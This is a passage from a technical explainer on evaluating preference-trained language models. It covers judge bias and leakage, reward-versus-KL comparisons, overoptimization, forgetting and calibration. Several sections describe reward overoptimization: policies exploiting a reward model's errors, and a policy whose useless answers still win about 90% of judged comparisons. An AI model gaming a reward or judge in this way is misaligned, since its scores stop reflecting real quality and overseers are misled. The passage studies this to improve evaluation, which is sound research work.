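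Familiar wording may explain much of this. On average, judges gave each token of a same-family answer about twice the probability they gave tokens in answers from other families. Adjusting for this reduced the same-family effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes the effect. The same mechanism could explain SFT's high leakage score, because SFT trains a student to write like its teacher, and the teacher presumably assigns high probability to such text too.

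Other studies disagree about how common self-preference is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. After correcting for human labels and unrelated judges, *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini had an excess preference of 10.0 points for its own answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 7.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know who had produced an answer, and that merely labeling an answer as the judge's own raised its score. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a study of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality found that eight favored their own answers and nine favored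 the other model's.

The bias seems to depend on the judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favored models from their own families but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Llama also showed the least bias in Li and colleagues' human comparison and the smallest difference in Awuni and colleagues' study. These Llama models are older, so a tester would need to check any current judge separately.

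Family preference is usually a smaller problem than leakage when comparing training methods. If the SFT, DPO and RLHF models all start from one base model, a judge from that model's family should favor them all by similar amounts, so comparing them directly cancels most of the bias. Leakage is less likely to cancel because it comes from the training data, which often differs between the methods.

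### Scoring the same models again

The most direct check is to evaluate the same models again with judges that had no part in training, preferably people, and see whether the models' ranking changes.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated human annotators with 13 combinations of language models and prompts, and used the same pool as critics during training and as judges afterward. The win rates below are against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

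| | Simulated judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| PPO on simulated labels | 46.8% | 43% |
| PPO on human labels | not tested | 55.1% |

PPO gained ten points over SFT when rated by the simulated judges that had labelled its training data, but gained nothing when rated by people. The policy may have learned those judges' tastes, but that may not be the only cause. Dubois, Li and colleagues had deliberately flipped 25% of the simulated labels to imitate human inconsistency, and PPO trained on consistent labels from a single GPT-4 prompt reached a 50% win rate with human judges. The noise can explain why the first policy was poor, but not why the simulated judges rated it so much higher than people did.

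AlpacaFarm also reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between its simulated and human rankings of methods. This is consistent with the table because the researchers retrained the methods on human labels for the human ranking, so in both rankings the judges came from the same source as the training labels. The correlation supports using the simulator to choose a method and then retraining with human data, but it doesn't show that people will like a model trained on simulated labels.

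Other rankings stayed the same when people replaced the model judges. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, people preferred RLAIF summaries to SFT summaries 71% of the time, and RLHF summaries to SFT summaries 73% of the time. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested an online form of DPO, in which PaLM 2-L labels new pairs of responses from the policy throughout training. Online DPO beat ordinary DPO with either PaLM 2-L or Gemini Pro as the judge. In a four-way comparison of summaries, people chose online DPO 58% of the time, ordinary DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, and the rest were ties.

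Leakage can't explain that result. The ordinary DPO and RLHF models were trained on human labels, so any bias in the human judges should have favored them. RLAIF used the same critic as online DPO and still did worst. Online DPO's answers were longer, but among answers of similar length, humans still rated them higher than those from the other methods.

The newer re-scoring studies mostly find that rankings stay stable when the judge changes, although none compares SFT, RLHF, DPO and RLAIF directly. The closest is *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), which compares policies trained with different kinds of reward. When GPT-4.1 replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the best method stayed first on all four benchmarks. In *User as Code* (2026), two judges, one from the same family as the answering model and one from another, ranked question-answering systems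 identically. In *GAUGE* (2026), a Claude judge raised Claude agents' scores by an extra 0.75 points on a seven-point scale compared with a GPT judge, but the two judges' rankings of the agents still had a correlation of 0.92.

Changing the critic can also make little difference. *DRT* (2026) repeated a reinforcement learning run on visual and mathematical reasoning with critics from different families, and final accuracy barely changed. The kind of task probably matters. Many of these stable results come from questions with definite answers, and Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematics and more on writing. AlpacaFarm used open-ended instructions, where a judge's taste can matter more.

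Some gains appear mainly in the judge's score. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that preference training improved results on every measure, but only very slightly on all except the AI judge's verdict. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) likewise reports that gains from RLAIF don't carry over to every evaluator.

Researchers often defend a judge by reporting how well it agrees with people. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), a Llama judge agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of safety verdicts and 84.8% of proactivity verdicts. High overall agreement doesn't rule out leakage. If most of the 15% of proactivity verdicts on which they disagreed favored one training method, they could easily decide a close comparison. Reporting agreement separately for each method would show whether the disagreements favor one of them.

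An unrelated judge can still give misleading results. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama policy whose answers were often useless but still won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, where the judge was GPT-4.1.

### When the critic is the right judge

A reasonable defense of using the critic as judge is that it tests whether training achieved its own goal. If developers train a model to satisfy a critic and the critic doesn't prefer the model's responses to new prompts, something went wrong in the optimization. Zhang and Ranganath used one model as both critic and judge in the experiments described in the previous section.

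Scoring a policy with the original critic is especially useful when the policy's rewards came from a separate model trained on that critic's labels. Liu, Yu and colleagues used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, to label training data for smaller judges, which then supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning, the policies eventually earned nearly perfect rewards from them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell.

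The same defense applies to comparing two optimizers trained on feedback from the same model. If PPO and online DPO both learn from PaLM 2-L's preferences, its judgments are a fair measure of which optimizer satisfies those preferences better. They can't show whether RLAIF is better than RLHF, because only RLAIF was trained to satisfy them. They also can't show that people would prefer the winner.

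Some recent studies avoid the problem by using judges that took no part in training. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) uses a panel of three judges from outside the teacher's and student's model families, and accepts a finding only if it holds for each judge separately. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) uses a Qwen critic for training and a Claude judge for evaluation.

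When no neutral judge is available, a tester comparing RLAIF with RLHF can use both the critic and people as judges. Each is probably biased toward the model trained on its own labels. If people rate the RLAIF model higher, or the critic rates the RLHF model higher, the result is good evidence because it goes against the expected bias. If each rates the model trained on its own labels higher, the tester has learned that both kinds of training worked, but not which model is better.

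## Comparing methods by reward and distance from the starting model

Researchers often compare preference-trained models by plotting average reward against KL divergence from the starting model. Each model is a point, and the checkpoints of one training run form a curve. The frontier is the highest reward any model reaches at each divergence.

Whether a plot of reward against KL divergence from the starting model compares methods fairly depends on whose reward it uses and whether divergence is actually undesirable. A tester can compute the divergence of an SFT, DPO or RLHF model without knowing how it was trained. RLHF also trades off these two quantities, with $\beta$ setting the weight on divergence. For a given $\beta$, the exact solution has the highest reward of any policy that diverges no more than it does, so solving for every $\beta$ would trace the best possible frontier. A method's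 distance below that frontier would then show how much more reward was possible at the same divergence.

### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so testers sample answers from the trained policy and average the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities:

$$\widehat{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x_i)}, \qquad y_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x_i).$$

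For the policy (0.2, 0, 0.8) and the reference model (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) from the first section, each sample of $y_1$ contributes $\log(0.2/0.3) = -0.41$ and each sample of $y_3$ contributes $\log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$. The average is 0.29 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). KL is never negative, but a single sample's contribution can be, so the estimate needs many samples. Here 256 samples would give a standard error of about 0.02. KL is harder to estimate for real answers because rare ones can contribute a lot. If the policy gives some answer once in a thousand tries and its log-ratio is 300, that answer adds 0.3 nats, but 256 samples will miss it 77% of the time.

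A tester also has to choose between KL per answer and KL per token. At 0.05 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a KL of 5 nats and a 200-token answer has a KL of 10. A method that makes answers longer therefore appears further from the starting model when KL is measured per answer, even if its KL per token is unchanged.

KL also depends on direction, though papers often call both versions "KL". The formula above estimates reverse KL, the version in the RLHF objective, by averaging over the trained policy's answers. Forward KL, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, averages over the reference model's answers instead. For the two models above, forward KL is infinite because the reference model gives $y_2$ 20% of the time and the policy never does.

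### Proxy and gold rewards

The best-known curves of this kind come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied how true quality changes when a policy optimizes an imperfect reward model. Measuring true quality with human raters would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

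The two optimization methods were PPO, mostly with no explicit KL penalty, and best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the model's weights unchanged and selects the answer with the highest proxy score from the $n$ the model writes.

Best-of-$n$ has a KL that needs no sampling to estimate. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer. Picking the best of $n$ multiplies that answer's probability by $nu^{n-1}$, so the KL is the average of $\log n + (n-1)\log u$ over the winning answers. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, which gives

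$$\text{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 16$ this is $2.7726 - 0.9375 \approx 1.84$ nats.

| $n$ | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL in nats | 0 | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 5.91 | 10.0 |

The derivation assumes that scores never tie and that the model almost never repeats an answer. If the model always gives the same answer, the KL is zero for any $n$. The formula doesn't depend on the reward model's quality, so picking the best of 16 by fixed random scores also gives a KL of 1.84 nats, without improving the answers.

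With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ and the starting model's average gold reward set to zero, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The fall is called reward overoptimization. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at 4 nats and returns to zero at 16. For any positive constants, each curve returns to zero at a fixed multiple of the KL at its peak, which is 4 for best-of-$n$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$ for reinforcement learning.

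The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then found that it held up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is good evidence that it doesn't just fit the data used to choose it. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, and they doubt that it holds there. Larger proxies delayed the decline. More preference data also raised gold scores, although, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, the study didn't find an explicit law for dataset size.

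### Whose reward goes on the vertical axis

Anyone who has trained an RLHF model already has a reward model, and using it to score the SFT and DPO models takes very little compute. But a policy trained to raise a reward model's score also learns to exploit that model's errors (see the first section), so the comparison unfairly favors the RLHF model.

Gao and colleagues prove a simple result that shows the size of the problem. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy reward $\hat{x}$, the expected gold reward is

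$$\hat{x}\;\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}.$$

If the variances are equal, an RLHF model that reaches a proxy reward of 2.0 by selecting on the proxy has an expected gold reward of only 1.0. Suppose a DPO model has a gold reward of 1.2 and hasn't learned the proxy's errors, so its expected proxy reward is also 1.2. RLHF then scores higher on the training reward model, 2.0 to 1.2, but DPO scores higher on the gold model, 1.2 to 1.0. A DPO model trained on the same pairs would probably learn some of the same errors, so the real bias may be smaller.

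A gold reward fixes this if no method can optimize it directly. The gold reward model would label one set of answer pairs. RLHF would fit its proxy reward model to those labels, DPO would train on the labeled pairs, and SFT would train on the preferred answers. The gold model would then score all three policies. Each method would learn about the gold reward from the same labels, so none would start with an advantage.

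The gold model may still be wrong about what people want. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and human intent. They also warn that errors may be correlated between reward models, in which case the gold model would miss some of the exploitation. Their experiment covers only reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$, so it doesn't compare reinforcement learning with SFT and DPO.

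### The same KL can mean different amounts of optimization

Even with a gold reward, comparing methods by their KL distance from the starting model is a problem. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach a similar point in optimization. In best-of-$n$, KL grows roughly with $\log n$ because every answer still comes from the starting model. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, each step starts from the previous step's policy, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

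"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization" between different algorithms. A change in phrasing that affects neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward can add a lot of KL, while a small change that adds little KL can alter behavior a lot. Best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. Best-of-$n$ therefore looks better if KL must stay small, but reinforcement learning looks better if only the highest gold reward matters.

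"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tested the KL penalty. A stronger penalty gave more proxy reward at a given KL, but no measurable gain in gold reward. Its effect on gold reward was similar to stopping the run early. The paper cautions that this result may depend on its settings, but it is a reason not to assume that a model with more proxy reward at the same KL is better.

SFT, DPO and RLHF differ even more in how they treat KL. RLHF penalizes it throughout training, while DPO applies $\beta$ only through a fixed set of preference pairs, so in practice the same $\beta$ doesn't lead to the same KL. In the first section's three-answer example, two policies with KLs of 1.20 and 0.29 nats both have zero DPO loss for any $\beta$.

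SFT has no KL term. If the starting model gives an example answer a probability of $e^{-100}$, a model that reproduces it perfectly has moved 100 nats on that prompt. Reproducing a paraphrase with the same content might have moved it only 20 nats. The KL of an SFT model therefore depends heavily on who wrote the examples and how long training ran. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a simplified model with one cluster of old behavior and one of new. In that model, SFT on new data alone drives the weight of the old cluster to zero, even though the model could represent both.

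KL also depends on which model it is measured from. RLHF and DPO usually start from an SFT model, and SFT starts from a pretrained one. If the SFT model is the reference, its own KL is zero by definition. If the pretrained model is the reference, the KL values for RLHF and DPO include the distance covered during SFT. Either reference can be useful, but a plot that measures each method from its own starting point can't be used to compare distances.

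### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it might seem safe from overoptimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this with DPO and two relatives. All three methods minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

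where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. DPO uses $g(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$, IPO (identity preference optimization) uses $(z-1)^2$, and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses $\max(0, 1-z)$.

The experiment used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, seven values of $\beta$, and 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. The researchers measured KL and win rate on 256 held-out prompts, at the end of one epoch and at four earlier checkpoints. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the researchers used the models' win rate as a substitute for the gold reward.

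Win rate rose with KL and then fell for all three methods. Runs with a loose constraint often peaked after a quarter of the data, after which KL kept growing while the win rate dropped. The 1-billion-parameter model did worst. It moved much further from its starting point than the larger models did at the same settings, and its win rate declined almost immediately. IPO moved less than DPO at the same $\beta$, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. So the same $\beta$ doesn't produce the same KL, even among methods closely related to DPO.

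The researchers fitted the reinforcement learning curve from the earlier study, using win rate in place of gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$, which is the best-of-$n$ curve apart from a constant, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they aren't enough to tell which formula is right.

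If no reward model was being exploited, the decline must have another cause. Rafailov and colleagues point out that preference data cover a tiny share of possible answers. Many policies can therefore minimize the loss, including ones that favor an answer nobody judged, as in the first section's three-answer example. In a toy experiment with a small recurrent network and a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The DPO results varied a lot between repeated runs, as expected if many policies minimize the loss.

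Longer answers did not fully explain the decline. Adding the length term described in the section on win rates to DPO changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline, and at low KL it produced worse models than ordinary DPO.

A low win rate at high KL can therefore have two causes. In RLHF, the policy learns to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. In DPO, probability can shift to answers that the loss never constrained. The two curves look alike, but one plots gold reward and the other plots win rate, and the experiments used different models and tasks, so overlaying the curves wouldn't show which method overoptimizes sooner.

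### Whether KL predicts forgetting

KL may work better for the narrower purpose of predicting forgetting. Training on a new task often makes a model worse at older ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that KL predicts how much a model forgets with both SFT and reinforcement learning.

Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on math, science questions and tool use. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers sampled for the same prompt. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, so these runs were not RLHF, and they had no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement learning models kept more of their scores on six older benchmarks than the SFT models did. The best predictor of how much a model's older scores fell was forward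 KL from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task, so a tester can compute it without any data from the old tasks.

Most of the evidence comes from a much smaller network, because the researchers could train it hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify clothing and to label handwritten digits, counting any odd label as correct for an odd digit and any even label as correct for an even one. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognized clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each quantity explained.

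| Quantity | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |

The SFT and reinforcement learning models fell on a single curve, so networks that had forgotten equally had about the same KL however they were trained. This is close to a direct check of measurement invariance. In the language models, forward KL explained less of the variation, with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

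Two further experiments suggest that how much a model forgets depends more on the distribution it learns than on the algorithm. In the small network, the researchers worked out which correct labels would move the model least from its starting point. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

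They tested only one preference method, SimPO, and only on the science questions. It behaved like SFT, with a larger KL from the starting model than the methods that sample from the current policy. They prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct policy closest to the starting model. The theorem only partly explains the finding, because it uses reverse KL and their best predictor is forward KL.

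Other researchers already use this measure. *GFT* (2026) compares SFT and GRPO by average KL on the training data, as a stand-in for forgetting, and its benchmark scores match the KL ranking. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the link between KL and forgetting in its theory.

Attempts to confirm the link between KL and forgetting have been less encouraging. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) estimated forward KL on 100 examples per model and found a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting across models, methods and datasets. A larger KL didn't always come with more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) fine-tuned two models on synthetic news and on biomedical documents, and compared KL with declines in instruction following and math.

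| Model | Training documents | Correlation, instruction following | Correlation, math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation is calculated from only six models, so it has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none does. The table shows that the link isn't strong enough to appear reliably in a small study, but it doesn't rule the link out.

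*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found two models with almost identical drift, 0.01093 and 0.01092, that retained 83% and 95% of their earlier performance. The experiment was small and measured drift by maximum mean discrepancy rather than KL. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that KL between outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting either, and suggests looking at how much of the model's internal circuitry survives.

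Two 2026 papers give stronger reason to doubt that SFT forgets more in the first place. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool use. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, it scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on older skills. In another experiment, well-tuned SFT matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* likewise found that in distillation, where one model learns from another's output probabilities, forgetting depended largely on the learning rate.

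The original comparison may have missed such settings. The SFT runs of Shenfeld and colleagues on language models used learning rates of $10^{-5}$ and higher. In the study by Padmanabhan and colleagues, $10^{-5}$ was the highest rate, and ordinary fine-tuning at that rate lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's instruction-following score by almost 15 points. The models and tasks differ, so this is only weak evidence. It also isn't evidence against KL as a predictor, since gentler training may move the model less. Joshi and colleagues didn't test KL, but they found that changes in the weights didn't predict forgetting, which fits the low $R^2$ for weights in the small network.

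Theory supports a more cautious version of the claim. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}_{\text{old}}},$$

where $B$ is the bound on the reward and $\text{KL}_{\text{old}}$ is the divergence per answer on the *old* task's prompts. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a KL of 0.02 nats limits the loss of accuracy to 10 points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. KL on the new task comes with no such guarantee, because a model can change little on the new prompts and a lot elsewhere.

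Forward KL on the new task is therefore a reasonable early warning of forgetting when the models share a starting point and a task, especially if nobody has tests for the skills at risk. Running such tests is more reliable when they exist. These studies provide almost no evidence about DPO or RLHF with a learned reward beyond the one SimPO experiment. Before using KL for those methods, a tester should plot the loss on old benchmarks against forward KL for several checkpoints from each method. If the methods fall on different curves, equal KL doesn't mean equal forgetting.

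## Confidence, calibration and diversity of outputs

Preference training can change how a model spreads probability over answers, even when its most likely answer stays the same. Calibration tests check whether a model is right as often as its confidence suggests. Other tests run the same prompt many times and count the different answers or the correct ones. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer tends to look overconfident on calibration tests and repetitive when sampled.

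### Three ways to read confidence

Three common measures of a model's confidence are token probability, agreement among repeated samples, and the percentage the model states when asked how sure it is. They can differ for the same question. Suppose a tester asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.60 as the first word of its answer. If the tester samples ten answers, nine could still name Canberra, because answers that begin with "It's" or "The capital is" don't count toward the 0.60. If the tester asks the model how sure it is, it might write "95%".

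Token probability works best when the possible answers form a short list, such as the letters A to D. Testers often divide by the total probability of the listed options, so that probability on other text doesn't count:

$$\hat c(y|x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\sum_{y' \in \text{options}} \pi_\theta(y'|x)}.$$

Confidence in an open-ended answer is hard to read directly from token probabilities because the answer has too many possible wordings. A common substitute, P(True), is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of "Yes" or "True". This is still a token probability, but it depends on how well the model judges answers as well as how it produces them.

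### Calibration error

The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, and compares the share of correct answers in each bin $B_b$ with the average confidence there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\big|.$$

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. One has a confidence of 0.70 on every question, and the other has a confidence of 0.95. Each model's answers all fall in one bin, so the model at 0.70 has an ECE of 0 and the model at 0.95 has an ECE of 0.25.

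Neither model's confidence helps identify the 30 wrong answers. A separate measure, AUROC, gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Both models score 50%, the same as guessing. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar real case. On a reading benchmark, one model had an ECE of only 2.3% because its stated confidence clustered around its accuracy, but its AUROC was 59%.

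ECE also depends on accuracy. A model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate, so training that raises its accuracy from 78% to 81% lowers its ECE from 0.22 to 0.19, even if it remains always certain. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The model at 0.70 has a Brier score of 0.21, and the model at 0.95 has a score of 0.27.

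### What each loss does to confidence

Suppose a model faces many yes-or-no questions that it can't tell apart, and "yes" is right for 70% of them. It has to give "yes" the same probability $p$ every time. If developers train it on the correct answers with SFT, the average loss is

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.7/p = 0.3/(1-p)$, so the best value is $p = 0.7$, which is how often "yes" is right. The loss is 0.61 at $p = 0.7$ and 0.93 at $p = 0.95$. Likewise, for any number of answers, the average loss equals a constant plus $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, where $q$ is the distribution of correct answers, so it is smallest when the model's probabilities match $q$.

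This argument holds only if the test questions resemble the training questions, the training answers are correct, and the model is flexible enough to represent $q$. Training must also stop before the model memorizes individual answers, because a model that has memorized them can reach zero loss with complete certainty and may be just as certain on new questions. The result applies to exact text, so if a correct answer has ten wordings, SFT calibrates the probability of each wording.

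Reward maximization instead favors always giving the more likely answer. Suppose "yes" is correct 70% of the time and the model says "yes" with probability $p$. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. A KL penalty keeps $p$ below 1, but often only slightly. With a reference model at 0.7 and $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution multiplies the odds of "yes" by $e^{0.4/0.1} \approx 55$, which raises $p$ to 0.992.

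DPO constrains only the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Suppose each training pair prefers the correct answer to the wrong one, so "yes" wins 70% of the pairs. By the formula in the section on fixed pairs, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of "yes" by $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$ this factor is about 23 million, so a model that started at 0.7 ends up almost completely certain. The policy would end at exactly 0.7 if $\beta$ were 1 and the reference model gave both answers equal probability. DPO's implicit rewards correctly predict that "yes" wins 70% of the time, but the policy's own probability is far too high. RLHF with a reward model fitted to the same pairs has the same optimum. With three or more possible answers, the loss may not determine the probability of the preferred one, as the three-answer example in the first section showed.

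### SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same questions

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes a similar theoretical argument and tests it on Qwen3 4B Instruct. The researchers trained the model for 1,600 more steps with SFT, GRPO (rewarding correct answers) or DPO, using questions from the same benchmarks. They measured confidence with normalized token probabilities on four multiple-choice tasks, and with P(True) on grade-school math and two versions of a trivia test. The figures are averages over the seven tasks.

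| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. The GRPO model's confidence values went to both extremes, making it overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. On a test of common sense, its second least confident group had an average confidence of 1.000 but was right only 54% of the time. The matching SFT group had an average confidence of 0.614 and was right 61% of the time. On trivia without reference documents, the GRPO model's fifth group had an average confidence of 0.011 but was right 44% of the time.

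This matters to anyone who uses confidence to decide when to act. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents whenever confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because few of its scores lay in between. After SFT, the same change increased the rate from 2% to 84%, so an operator could use the threshold to control how often the system looks up documents.

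SFT led in this setup, but the setup favored it. All three methods trained on the P(True) question. SFT trained on a mix of right and wrong answers with the correct "Yes" or "No" for each, so its loss directly controlled the quantity the test measured. SFT usually trains on good answers alone, which doesn't teach the model to judge whether an answer is right. DPO was also at a disadvantage because its rejected answer for the math and trivia questions was an empty string, so those pairs taught the model only to prefer answering to saying nothing.

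The experiment also doesn't show that GRPO or DPO damages calibration. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, and both methods lowered its ECE. Xie and colleagues attribute this to higher accuracy. GRPO's results fit that explanation, since the ECE of a model that is nearly always certain should fall by about as much as its accuracy rises. GRPO's accuracy rose by 2.4 points and its ECE fell by 2.8 points. DPO worsened AUROC, but GRPO did not. The experiment does show that SFT can repair the confidence of a model that reinforcement learning has already sharpened.

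### Base models and instruction-tuned models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base versions of six models, before any fine-tuning, with their instruction-tuned versions. The models come from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and the questions come from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam mentioned in the first section. The paper also tests the tuned models with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The table gives ECE averaged over the six models.

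| Reading | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Stated in words ("very low" to "very high") | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Every base model was better calibrated than its tuned version under all four readings, although tuning raised accuracy. The developers used several fine-tuning methods one after another, so these figures can't separate the effects of SFT, RLHF and DPO.

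The stated scores look worse than they would in normal use because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence in all four options for each question, three of which are wrong. A model that always says "100%" would get an ECE of 0.75, however many questions it could answer. They cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues that found stated scores to be better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models. On average, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps partly because they used all four options.

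Tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as the assistant's own message than when the same answer appeared as the user's. The difference was 16 points when confidence was measured with P(True), 18 points when models stated it as a percentage, and 27 points when they expressed it in words. A comparison of training methods should therefore put the answer in the same speaker's message for every model.

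Agreement among samples gives a similar result. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure confidence over the meanings of sampled answers, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as the same answer. They find that base models are well calibrated by this measure on open-ended questions, even though pretraining doesn't explicitly train for this. Their theory predicts such calibration whenever a model can easily predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed among the possible meanings. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning each break this calibration. If a tester lets an RLHF model reason first but has an SFT model answer directly, a difference in calibration could therefore come from the reasoning rather than the training.

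### A table in which DPO beats SFT

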